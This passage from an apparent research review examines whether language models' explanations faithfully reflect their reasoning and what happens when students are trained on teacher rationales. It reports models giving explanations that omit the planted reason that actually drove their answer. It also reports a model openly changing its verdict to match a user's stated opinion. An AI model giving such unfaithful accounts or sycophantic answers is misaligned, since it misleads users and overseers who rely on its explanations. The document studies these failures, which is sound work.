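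| Model | Item still listed, absurd reason | Item still listed, plausible reason | Absurd reason acknowledged | Plausible reason acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4 | 43.6 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1 | 7.1 | 17.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8 | 13.9 | 1.0 | 14.2 |

Without the planted reason, all three models listed the item more than 99% of the time, so the reasoning affected the answer. The explanations that followed mostly left out the planted reason and gave others, such as a wish for a diversity of fields. Text that a model writes before its answer can therefore help cause that answer even when the model's later explanation is false.

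The acknowledgement rates are probably a little too low, because the researchers report asking the follow-up question after all 30,000 altered runs, including those in which the item stayed on the list and there was nothing to acknowledge. This affects DeepSeek-R1 most. Even so, Qwen3-235B acknowledged the plausible reason four times as often as the absurd one, although it removed the item about equally often with either reason.

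### Predicting answers to altered questions

Mayne and colleagues designed a test that doesn't depend on tricking the model. They turned seven public datasets into yes-or-no questions about short profiles, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease. They paired each profile with another real record that differed in at most two features. Five models then predicted how the model under study would answer the question about the second record, with and without seeing its explanation of its first answer.

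The researchers divide the simulatability gain by the largest gain possible. If explanations raise the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 79%, they add 9 of a possible 30 points, so the normalised gain is 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the normalised gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and the raw gain from 3.8 to 10.8 points. Explanations helped most for questions about diabetes (42.8%) and least for moral dilemmas about whom a car should spare (6.0%).

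Even in this positive case, a substantial share of the explanations, between 5% and 15%, were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors were wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, four men would die if the car went straight on and four women would die if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

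Some failures are unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer twice. To estimate how many, the researchers sampled repeated answers from two models and calculated the highest normalised gain any explanation could achieve. For Qwen3-32B, the limit was 77.8% and the actual gain was 35.6%. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the limit was 91.0% and the actual gain was 34.9%. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100% in both models.

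A more serious doubt is whether the gain has much to do with faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and for the other four families it fell by 1.7 to 3.0 points. The drop in all five families suggests that a model's explanations do convey something specific to that model. But other models' explanations still produced about nine-tenths of the gain, much as in Hong and Roth's experiment, so the predictors mostly learned how a competent model might justify that answer.

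In a related test, a model edits the question so that its own answer should change, and researchers check whether the answer does change. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran this test on ten models, using film reviews and sentence pairs. The share of successful edits rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend of this kind among proprietary models. The tests measure different things, since a larger model may also succeed just by being a better editor. For example, changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" would change almost any model's verdict on a review, and a model needs no special knowledge of its own workings to make that edit.

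Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the model to identify its key reasons before editing. The edits then overlapped more with passages that people had marked as important but changed the model's answer less often. So a prompt can make explanations look more sensible to people while making them less faithful.

### Learning the task or learning the teacher

How much faithfulness matters for training depends on what the student is supposed to learn. A faithful explanation of a bad method helps a student imitate the teacher but not solve the problem, as with the teacher that added up every number in the pen problem. Unfaithful explanations can still teach a good method. If a teacher copies its answers from notes in its prompt but writes correct derivations, and every note is right during training, a student that learns from the derivations will learn to multiply and subtract.

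Now suppose 20 of the next 100 notes are wrong. The teacher copies them all and gets 80 questions right. The student, which has no notes, gets all 100 right but agrees with the teacher on only 80. A faithful rationale, "I copied the note", would let an observer who can see the notes predict all 100 of the teacher's answers.

Cetin and colleagues' student models also learned a great deal from a teacher that had been given the solutions it explained. Lee and colleagues' answer-conditioned traces harmed the students trained on them, but most of the harm from the worst traces came from the line that stated the answer early. Deleting that line did not make the traces faithful.

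Neither experiment compares faithful and unfaithful rationales that are otherwise alike. This comparison is hard to arrange because it requires two teacher models that write equally good arguments and differ only in whether they used those arguments to reach their answers.

### A student that follows its own rationale

*SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) addresses a different gap, between the student's rationale and the student's answer. The concern is that a student might write a rationale and then answer without using it, because the wording of the question already gives away the answer. To address this, *SCOTT* changes both how the teacher writes rationales and how the student is trained.

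The teacher, a model with 20 billion parameters, sees the correct answer and writes a rationale for it. Left to itself, it tends to produce text that would fit any answer. When asked why someone with back pain would not enjoy picking strawberries, it wrote that the back is part of the body and is not a fruit. Contrastive decoding discourages such text by comparing each possible next token under the right answer, a, and under a wrong one, a′. The teacher picks the token t with the highest value of

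$$\log P(t \mid q, a, r_{<t}) + \log \frac{P(t \mid q, a, r_{<t})}{P(t \mid q, a', r_{<t})},$$

where q is the question and r₍<t₎ is the rationale so far. The first term keeps the text fluent. The second rewards tokens that become more likely because of the answer.

As an invented example, suppose "fruit" has a probability of 0.30 whichever answer the teacher sees, so its score is log 0.30, or about −1.2. Suppose "spine" has a probability of 0.20 under the right answer and 0.02 under the wrong one. Its score is −1.6 + 2.3, or about 0.7, so the teacher picks it even though its probability is lower. The actual rationale for the strawberry question changed in this way and began with the statement that the spine supports the body.

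Human judges rated 100 StrategyQA rationales from ordinary decoding and 100 from contrastive decoding. They found that 48% of the ordinary rationales and 63% of the contrastive ones supported the answer, though their agreement with each other was only fair. Contrastive decoding still left more than a third of the rationales without a proper argument. One gives the daily sodium limit as 2.4 grams and the sodium in a dozen pickles as 0.5 grams, yet concludes that pickles are bad for high blood pressure.

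For the student, a T5 model with 3 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues added counterfactual training. The teacher also writes a rationale r′ for the wrong answer, in this case for why someone with back pain would enjoy the picking. The student receives the question and this rationale and has to give the wrong answer. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(r, a \mid q) \;-\; \log P(a' \mid q, r').$$

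The second term covers only the answer, so the student never learns to write the misleading rationale. A tag marks each example as one kind or the other. Because the same question now leads to different answers, the student can't answer from the question alone and has to use the rationale.

On four question-answering datasets, both changes raised faithfulness, which the researchers measured as the simulatability gain from the student's rationales, while accuracy stayed about the same. Students trained on human rationales were slightly more accurate than the others, but their answers seem to have depended little on the rationales they wrote. When the researchers replaced half of the tokens in those rationales at random, accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by only 1.1 points. SCOTT students lost more accuracy when their rationales were damaged and gained more when they were improved, so they are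 easier to correct but also more affected by their own mistakes.

A later retest of SCOTT was much less favourable. Dai and colleagues included it in their comparison of training on rationales with training on answers alone. The table below shows accuracy on new questions of the kinds used in training, and average accuracy over all five test sets. Faithfulness is again the simulatability gain, averaged over two simulators, on the same kinds of questions as in training.

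| Training | Accuracy, same kinds (%) | Accuracy, all sets (%) | Faithfulness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | 51.5 | 48.2 | – |
| Rationale, then answer | 54.2 | 41.8 | 35.3 |
| Rationale and answer as separate tasks | 42.4 | 43.2 | 3.3 |
| SCOTT | 42.4 | 30.8 | 32.8 |
| Dai and colleagues' own method | 59.4 | 49.6 | 36.2 |

SCOTT did worse than ordinary distillation on all three measures, but the comparison may not be entirely fair. Dai and colleagues probably tested only half of the method, since they describe SCOTT only as adding counterfactual data. The other half, contrastive decoding, needs the teacher's token probabilities, and they treat their teacher, ChatGPT, as a black box.

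The table is also evidence that faithfulness and accuracy don't always go together. SCOTT and the separate-task method have the same accuracy on familiar kinds of questions, but their faithfulness differs by a factor of ten. On average across all the sets, the less faithful student is 12 points more accurate. Dai and colleagues' own method does well on both measures. It trains the student to write a rationale from the question and, as a separate step, to answer from the question and the rationale together.

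### Faithful explanations as examples in a prompt

The most direct comparison of more and less faithful explanations involves no training. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, put six worked examples in a model's prompt and measured its accuracy on new questions. The study covers four models and six benchmarks. Its results concern what a model can use immediately from its prompt, and may not carry over to fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters.

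The examples were questions the model had got wrong. The researchers asked it to explain the correct answer, scored the explanations for faithfulness in two ways, and compared the highest- and lowest-scoring explanations with a random selection. Both measures test whether the model's answer changes after it rewrites the explanation to support a different answer, and one averages this with two other checks. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in points, relative to random selection. The right-hand column leaves out GSM8K, where a few extreme results dominate.

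| Explanations in the prompt | All six benchmarks | Without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Most faithful, combined measure | +1.0 | −0.3 |
| Most faithful, rewriting check alone | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| Least faithful, combined measure | −3.5 | −3.2 |
| Least faithful, rewriting check alone | −4.1 | +2.8 |

Choosing faithful explanations raises scores by about one point at best. Choosing unfaithful ones lowers them by 3.2 points on average, but most of that comes from one model's 55-point drop on one benchmark. By the other measure of faithfulness, the least faithful explanations improved scores outside GSM8K. The selection also changes which questions appear in the prompt, so even these small differences may have a cause other than faithfulness.

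The two measures classified about half of the explanations differently. Some of this disagreement comes from the scoring, because the researchers counted only the top quarter as faithful on the combined measure. If the other measure classified a larger share as faithful, some disagreement was inevitable. But the disagreement also means that explanations called "faithful" in one study may be quite different from those called "faithful" in another.

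Other properties of the explanations mattered more than faithfulness. When examples were selected at random, accuracy averaged 68.6% without explanations, 70.6% with the model's own explanations and 77.0% with explanations from GPT-4o-mini. Three of the four models were not GPT-4o-mini, so its explanations could not describe their reasoning. Swapping explanations between examples from the same benchmark lowered accuracy by 3.8 to 10.2 points on average, depending on their source. When a model had answered incorrectly, an explanation of the correct answer helped more, on average, than the model's explanation of its own answer, although only the latter could have been faithful.

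### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

People who monitor a model do need its explanations to be faithful, and several groups now train models for this directly. Hase and Potts's Counterfactual Simulation Training rewards reasoning that lets a simulator predict the model's answer to an altered question.

In the main setting, the model answers a question that contains a hint and an altered version without the hint. The simulator reads the original question and the model's reasoning and answer, then predicts the model's answer to the altered version. If the hint changed the answer from yes to no, reasoning that mentions the hint's influence lets the simulator predict yes, and the model earns the reward. If the hint made no difference, claiming that it did would mislead the simulator. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model follows hints, so the model can keep following them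 just as often as long as its reasoning reveals their influence.

When the reasoning fails, the model gets up to ten attempts at rewriting it so that the simulator succeeds. Training then raises the probability of the successful text (r⁺, with answer y⁺) and lowers that of the failed text (r⁻, with answer y⁻):

$$\mathcal{L} = -R \log P(r^+, y^+ \mid x) \;-\; 0.4\, R \log\big(1 - P(r^-, y^- \mid x)\big).$$

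The weight R depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator compared with seeing the answer alone.

On SNLI, the share of influential hints that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. Hase and Potts combine both kinds of error in one score, the geometric mean of the detection rate and the share of harmless cases correctly passed, so a simulator that never flags a hint scores zero. This score rose by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. Prompting helped much less, and even with the best prompt, which described the whole test, Qwen3-235B scored 25 points below the trained version.

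In one example, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat the doughnut her husband was saving, and the prompt adds that the user thinks the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning plays down the offence and reaches "no" without discussing the influence of that opinion. After training, the model writes that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and would normally deserve a "yes", but that it will "adjust my response to align with your perspective", and it answers "no".

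The improvement extends to hints the model never saw in training. Rewriting also did better than pure reinforcement learning on these hints, scoring 81% against about 67%. A smaller version of the model, trained with hints on MMLU, improved by 28 to 47 points on three other datasets. But training hardly helped with hints against an option, such as a fake code comment marking it as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 53% to 57% on these hints, compared with 34% to 72% on hints in favour of an option.

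Ordinary changes to the question proved even harder. A model wrote the altered questions, for instance by replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a different substance. Training raised the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, accuracy rose only because the model's answers became easier to predict, even for a simulator that never saw the reasoning. Training on hints did not help with these ordinary changes, or vice versa.

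The training did not improve the model's accuracy on the tasks themselves. Accuracy usually changed by no more than 1 or 2 points, and Hase and Potts report a small drop overall. They suspect that adding a reward for correct answers would remove this drop.

### Explanations built from the word that matters most

Doi and colleagues built faithful explanations by experiment instead of waiting for the model to write them. They removed each word of an input in turn and measured how much the probability of the model's own answer ŷ fell:

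$$I(w) = P(\hat{y} \mid x) - P(\hat{y} \mid x \text{ without } w).$$

In "I hate waking up early", the most influential word might be "hate". The researchers turned this word into three kinds of explanation, in which the model had to name the word, blank it out, or replace it with one that would change the answer, such as "love". An explanation passes the test if making the edit changes the model's answer.

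These explanations are only approximately faithful, because a single word rarely decides an answer. On a set of social media posts, 30.4% of the constructed word-naming explanations for the larger of two models (13 billion parameters) passed, compared with 13.4% of the model's own. After training, new explanations for such posts passed more often in all three styles, rising from 14.0% to 25.5% for naming words, from 11.0% to 20.4% for blanking them out and from 30.3% to 59.5% for replacing them. A few combinations of model, task and style got worse.

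Training in one style often helped with the others, which suggests that the model learned more than an output format. Only training to name words transferred reliably to new tasks. A model trained to name words in social media posts improved by 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on news topics. Naming words was also the only style in which training consistently helped when the explanation could contain several words.

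Doi and colleagues' figures show large drops in the models' accuracy, although they conclude that it did not fall significantly. After training on word-naming explanations, the larger model's accuracy rose from 71.2% to 78.8% on social media posts but fell from 81.4% to 65.3% on sentence pairs and from 81.5% to 59.7% on news topics. A model that has become less confident in its answers may also change them more readily when a word is removed, so some of the gain in faithfulness may come from instability. In these tasks, more faithful explanations did not consistently come with more accurate answers.

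### Training on thousands of measured prompt changes

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, collects a wider range of causes than planted hints and single words. Its system, CHIVE, samples 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An investigating model searches the responses for unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour recurs.

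In one case, a Gemma model misread a short random-number function, giving the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The error appeared in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

Each investigation yields a written explanation and measured outcomes. The researchers trust only the outcomes, which they turn into claims that a certain edit would change a certain behaviour. They count a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by at most 15. Each training example consists of the model's own conversation followed by one claim, with "Yes" or "No" as the target. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such examples and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000.

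The researchers tested transfer with planted hints, which neither training set targeted. They asked each model whether removing the hint would change its answer. In the table, the first number is the percentage of influential hints where the model correctly said yes, and the second is the percentage of harmless hints where it wrongly said yes. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, read the same conversations for comparison.

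| Model and hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100 / 100 | 82 / 9 | 67 / 12 |
| Qwen3-8B, hints on MMLU | 99 / 99 | 83 / 53 | 75 / 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 32 / 3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, hints on MMLU | 19 / 1 | 45 / 1 | 62 / 3 |

The smaller model at first answered yes to nearly everything. Training taught it to discriminate, very well for opinions and much less well for MMLU. The larger model still missed 89% of the influential opinions. Its probabilities separated influential opinions from the rest better than its yes-or-no answers did, so part of the problem is its threshold for answering yes. On new investigations of the usual kind, including some from an automated red-teaming tool, both trained models came close to Opus 4.8. The training transferred more broadly than in Hase and Potts's work, but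 Karvonen and colleagues note that most of the behaviours are fairly simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story.

Answering yes or no is also easier than explaining. When the researchers trained the models on the written explanations instead, the larger model's accuracy at naming a hint as the cause rose from 59% to 68%, while the smaller model did not improve. On other behaviours, the trained models' explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

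Tools that describe a model's internal activity did not help either. With three of them, Opus 4.8 judged the claims no better than it had from the conversation alone. One tool's output described both the prompt feature and the behaviour in most cases, but explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims.

Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of the same size on identical claims about Qwen's behaviour, then repeated this with claims about Llama's. In both cases the other model learned to predict the behaviour as well as the model itself did, so the researchers found no sign that a model draws on private knowledge of its own workings. However, an earlier study of the same pair had found some signs of such knowledge with planted hints, and the small advantage Mayne and colleagues found for self-explanations also suggests it. At least for these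 yes-or-no predictions, a student could learn about its teacher from measured outcomes, without any explanation from the teacher.

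## Better answers with less accurate explanations

A student trained on rationales also writes its own, which people may read to check an answer and developers may use to train another model. Training can improve the student's answers while making these rationales less accurate. The clearest evidence of this comes from medicine.

### A medical student model, judged step by step

In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on rationales from a DeepSeek-V3 teacher for questions from MedQA-USMLE, a multiple-choice set modelled on the US medical licensing exam. The rationales had passed a correctness filter. On 1,273 test questions, training raised the student's accuracy from 72.9% to 76.3% when it answered each question once, and from 74.7% to 84.4% when it answered each question 64 times and the most common answer counted. Its confidence also matched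 its accuracy more closely after training.

The researchers then took one of the student's rationales per question, split it into steps and had another model, Kimi-K2.6, judge each step separately. They gave Kimi the question, the options, the right answer and the single step, and told it to ignore tone and fluency and decide only whether the step contained a factual error. Judging steps separately keeps a false step from being overlooked because the whole argument is convincing.

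Of the student's steps that Kimi judged, 30.6% contained an error before training and 50.3% did afterwards, compared with 17.3% for the teacher's steps. The average number of correct steps per rationale fell from 5.6 to about 3.2, while the number of false steps rose from 2.4 to about 3.2.

Wrong answers do not explain the increase. On the 784 questions where the student's rationale ended in the right answer both before and after training, the error rate still rose from 22.1% to 37.5%.

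A clinical expert also judged 150 steps without knowing which model had written them. The estimated error rates were 27.4% before training, 40.7% after training and 2.4% for the teacher. These figures are rough because they come from one expert and a small sample that the researchers reweighted to match Kimi's overall results.

### Direction and size

Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison with other judges and other ways of preparing the text. The table gives the percentage of judged steps that contained an error.

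| Check | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi, main test | 30.6 | 50.3 |
| Kimi, right answer hidden | 28.8 | 46.2 |
| Kimi, writing styles swapped | 26.1 | 47.7 |
| Kimi, text cut into groups of sentences | 60.1 | 77.5 |
| GLM-4-32B | 9.7 | 17.3 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 18.2 | 26.0 |

The style check was needed because the student often wrote numbered lists before training and smooth prose afterwards. Kimi rewrote the pre-training steps as prose and the post-training steps as a numbered outline, and the gap remained. Kimi also judged the rewritten steps, so this check is not fully independent. Style did affect GLM's judgments, as its gap grew from 7.7 to 14.3 points without the instruction to ignore style.

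Length can't explain the increase either. The rationales became shorter, from 8.8 steps to 7.0 on average, and the gap was still 17.4 points among steps of similar length.

The two smaller judges, GLM and Hunyuan, add limited support because they gave no verdict on more than half of the steps. If all of those steps were correct, the gap would shrink to 1.6 points for GLM and 0.25 for Hunyuan. Kimi left steps undecided far less often, and its gap stays near 18 points whether those steps count as correct or incorrect.

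The error rate before training ranges from 9.7% to 60.1%, depending on the judge and on how the text is divided. Some judges are stricter than others, and a longer piece of text has more chances to contain an error. Jiang and colleagues therefore treat the increase in errors as a firmer result than any particular rate, and they don't claim that half of the trained student's steps are false. Every comparison used the same questions and judge before and after training, and the error rate rose each time.

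Hiding the right answer from Kimi weakens one of the more specific findings. In the main test, the error rate for steps that proposed or weighed a diagnosis rose from 31.1% to 61.8%. When Kimi was not given the right answer, the rate rose only from 33.2% to 43.3%, and the increase per question was not statistically significant. In the main test, Kimi had probably marked some reasonable alternative diagnoses as errors because they didn't match the answer it was given.

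### Where the extra right answers came from

Most of the gain in voted accuracy came from questions the student had nearly got right before training. On 196 questions, the right option had been the second most common among the student's 64 answers, and training made it the most common on 123 of them. Of the 48 questions where the right option had never come up, training fixed only 7.

A small shift in the answers can change the result of a vote. If 34 of the 64 answers agree on a wrong option and 30 are right, changing three of the wrong answers to the right one reverses the outcome. Averaged over all questions, the share of right answers rose by 4.7 points, about half as much as voted accuracy. The student could thus choose better among the options without better medical knowledge to put in its rationales. Even on the questions where the right option had come second, the error rate for steps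 rose by 10.9 points.

Jiang and colleagues measured the probabilities the student gave to the four options before it wrote anything and again after each step of its rationale. Before the rationale, the option it would eventually choose had an average probability of 0.75 in the untrained student and 0.64 in the trained one. The trained student also settled on its choice slightly later. Training had therefore not simply led the student to choose first and invent reasons afterwards.

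After training, errors were more common, but words such as "may" and "likely" were hardly more common, so the wording would give readers little warning. Steps containing these words were still more often false than steps without them.

### Other students and other subjects

The same procedure gave different results for other students and other kinds of questions. Each cell shows the percentage before and after training.

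| Student and test | Right answers | Steps with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, MedQA | 74.6 → 80.8 | 31.5 → 37.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, MedQA | 81.8 → 84.2 | 22.8 → 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 66.8 → 73.6 | 31.2 → 45.5 |
| Mistral-7B, MedQA | 48.6 → 67.6 | 56.5 → 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedMCQA (other medical questions) | 59.6 → 59.4 | 32.2 → 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K (mathematics) | 92.4 → 92.6 | 6.7 → 11.3 |
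| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge (school science) | 92.6 → 94.6 | 9.2 → 8.6 |

Larger students lost less accuracy in their steps. On MedMCQA, the student trained on MedQA showed the full drop in step accuracy but answered no more questions correctly.

Mistral-7B is the exception in medicine. It started with so many errors that imitating the teacher seems to have improved its steps as well as its answers. The improvement in its steps is uncertain, because Kimi left 14.9% of them undecided after training and almost none before. If all the undecided steps were wrong, the error rate would be about 57% both before and after training.

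On the science questions, where rationales are short and closely tied to the answer, the rate of step errors hardly changed. In mathematics it rose, but the teacher's steps contained more errors (8.8%) than the untrained student's. Jiang and colleagues therefore don't count mathematics as a repeat of the medical result, in which the student made more step errors after learning to imitate a more accurate teacher.

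*Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) similarly reports that during training on mathematics and code, models gave more right answers but their reasoning was correct less often. However, the paper counts reasoning as incorrect if a step is missing, and the models' reasoning also became shorter, so some of the decline may reflect skipped steps rather than wrong ones.

### Right answers with invalid steps

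Medical judges disagree about what counts as an error, but a program can check every step of some school mathematics. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used a generator called iGSM, which writes word problems and records which quantities each step needs. One problem asks how many organs a salt marsh contains, given facts about its manatees and their organs. Every result is the remainder after division by 23, so 21 + 18 gives 16.

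The models had 124 million parameters and were trained from scratch on solutions with up to 15 operations. The generator produced these solutions, so every step in them was valid. The checker accepts a trace if each step uses the right quantities, those quantities are already defined, the arithmetic is correct, and the trace ends with the requested quantity.

| Operations needed | Right answers (%) | Right answers with an invalid trace (%) |
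|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 83.3 | 7.5 |
| 21 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| 22 | 67.8 | 21.4 |
| 23 | 58.0 | 31.6 |

A right answer becomes weaker evidence that the steps are valid as problems get harder than those in training. On problems with 23 operations, two training runs differed by about ten points in accuracy, but 68% of right answers had a valid trace in both. In a run twice as long, the share was 71%.

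Invalid steps can lead to the right answer by coincidence. On problems with 23 operations, 377 right answers followed a trace whose main fault was a step with the wrong inputs. In 234 of these, the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one or led to the same result. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero erased the error. Such coincidences are common when there are only 23 possible values, so invalid steps would probably lead to the right answer less often in ordinary arithmetic. Nearly half of the invalid traces on these problems were also malformed, which a reader might notice. The rest had correct form and arithmetic, and their only errors were in how they used the problem.

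Puduppully and colleagues also repeated the experiment in which Valmeekam and colleagues gave each maze another maze's trace. They got a quite different result, probably because each step here needs numbers from earlier ones. A model trained on traces from unrelated problems got 81.7% right within the training range, compared with 87.6% for a model trained on answers alone. On 15-operation problems it got 19.9%, while the model trained on valid traces got 98.8%. Scrambling roughly the first fifth of each trace barely reduced accuracy, even though it made every trace invalid. A trace can therefore be useful without being a valid derivation, as long as enough of it is still about the right problem.

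Some apparent signs of good reasoning came directly from the training text. An earlier study found that iGSM models compute only the quantities they need, and took this as evidence of planning. At 15 operations, 99.9% of traces contained only the needed quantities when the training solutions did too, compared with 40.2% when the training solutions computed every quantity in the problem.

### Copying length without copying judgement

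Length is another feature that a student can imitate. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) takes the first half of its title from a Chinese story about someone who copies how people walk in the city of Handan and forgets how to walk normally. The researchers compared the length of each model's reasoning with the time people took to answer questions in arithmetic, logic and everyday judgement. They tested DeepSeek-R1, six students trained on its traces and closely matched models without that training.

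DeepSeek-R1 wrote more on questions that took people longer, with an average correlation of 0.64. The correlation was 0.53 for the models that weren't trained on R1's traces and 0.34 for the students, which were. The students wrote about as much as R1 overall, but their pattern of long and short traces was no more similar to R1's than that of the models without this training. The students were still more accurate than those models on average, at 90.0% compared with 85.7%.

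Hu and colleagues conclude that students multiply their earlier length by about 2.44 whatever the difficulty. That can't be the whole explanation. If C is the length of a model's reasoning on a question, then

$$\log(2.44\,C) = \log 2.44 + \log C,$$

which adds the same amount for every question. The researchers correlated the logarithms of length and time, so a constant multiplier would have left the correlation unchanged, yet it fell. The figure of 2.44 comes from each model's average number of tokens per right answer, and it does not describe individual questions. What the data do show is that the students spread the extra length less in line with human difficulty. Human time is also an imperfect guide to how much reasoning a model needs.

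Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, likewise found that students could become more accurate without reproducing their teachers' reasoning. They measured how similar the reasoning was by counting overlapping words, so a student that gave its teacher's argument in different words would score poorly.

### Form without knowledge

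A choice among four options carries at most 2 bits of information, while the rationale behind it may contain a dozen claims about symptoms, causes and tests. The correctness filter checks almost none of these claims.

Suppose the teacher often rules out a disease by naming a symptom the patient lacks. The student can learn this pattern from many examples, but to apply it correctly to a new disease, it must also have learned that disease's symptoms. If it hasn't, it can still write a fluent sentence that names the wrong symptom. The mistake may not affect the answer if the disease is one of the wrong options.

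Jiang and colleagues propose a similar explanation, though they have not identified what happens during training. Their explanation fits the smaller increase in errors among larger students, which probably know more medicine. A Qwen3-8B student trained on rationales from Qwen3-14B, a weaker teacher, also made fewer step errors (41.1%) than the one trained on DeepSeek's. But Qwen3-14B is from the same model family as the student, so its rationales may simply have been easier to imitate.

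The student may also lose knowledge it had. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned a model on a mixture of facts it knew and new ones. As it learned the new facts, its accuracy on other facts it had known fell by about 15 points. Training only on known facts caused no such loss. New facts about invented places with realistic names reduced accuracy, while a million facts about random identifiers had almost no effect. Kaplan and colleagues infer that new facts interfere with similar ones already stored. If the model had merely learned to answer whether or not it knew, any new facts should have caused a similar loss. They reduced the loss to about 2 points by penalising changes in the model's predictions. Medical rationales contain many facts about similar diseases, so the same interference is plausible there, but the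 medical audit did not test for it.

Results on factual questions are consistent with some loss of general knowledge. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five models that had learned to reason only from a teacher's outputs. Each model's average accuracy across two sets of factual questions was 0.4 to 9.6 points lower than that of the model it started from. Four models trained with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning did better on both sets than their non-reasoning counterparts. The two groups contain different models, so the training method may not be the only cause of the difference.

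Training a student on the teacher's full token probabilities may not fill the gaps in its factual knowledge. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) found that such training improved reasoning but taught a partly trained student fewer facts than ordinary next-token training. The facts the student still lacked tended to be those the teacher was least certain about, so the teacher's guidance was weakest on them.

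### Rationales as the next model's training data

Developers who reuse a student's rationales would normally keep only those that reach the right answer. In the medical audit, this filter lowers the trained student's step error rate from 50.3% to 40.5%, still well above the 30.6% in the untrained student's unfiltered rationales. Jiang and colleagues did not train a second student, so their results don't show how much harm these errors would do.

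In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, Zhang (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters for five rounds on its own GSM8K solutions. One version filtered the solutions only by whether the answer was right. Another added checks that recomputed the arithmetic, looked for quantities that changed without explanation and rejected impossible values, such as a negative number of people. These checks removed 34% of the solutions with right answers.

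| Filter | Start | Round 2 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Right answer | 80.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| Right answer and step checks | 80.5 | 86.7 | 91.0 |

The two filters gave nearly the same accuracy after two rounds but differed by 5.2 points after five. Small errors could build up when each model learns from the last, which may help reconcile this result with Yu and colleagues' finding that training once on traces with wrong answers did little harm. The evidence comes from only one model and one kind of problem. The test also limited the model's output to 2,048 tokens, so some of the improvement may come from learning to finish within that limit.

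*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) reports that code models retrained repeatedly on their own output eventually performed worse than they had at the start, with every filter tested. Filters from outside the model generally delayed the decline longer than the model's own judgement did.

Later reinforcement learning might improve the answers without improving the steps, as it did for Valmeekam and colleagues' maze-solving student models. Developers can reward or filter the steps themselves when a program can recompute them. No such program exists for most claims about symptoms and diagnoses, and few clinicians are available to check them, which is one reason developers turn to model-written medical rationales.

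## Explanations that convince judges and readers

When no program can check a claim, developers often ask a person or another model whether a rationale looks right. They can then use approval as a filter, keeping only approved rationales in the training set, or as a reward, making approved text more probable. Either way, the student learns from whatever convinces the judge. This works well for errors the judge can see, but it leaves convincing errors in the data.

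### How approval selects convincing errors

Suppose a teacher writes 1,000 rationales, of which 400 are wrong. Of the wrong ones, 300 are clumsy and 100 are convincing, like the pen problem's argument that opened boxes no longer count as stock. The judge approves 80% of the right rationales, 80% of the convincing wrong ones and 10% of the clumsy ones.

| Kind of rationale | Written | Approved | Share before filter | Share after filter | Share after a second round |
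|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 480 | 60.0% | 81.4% | 85.1% |
| Wrong but convincing | 100 | 80 | 10.0% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
| Wrong and clumsy | 300 | 30 | 30.0% | 5.1% | 0.7% |

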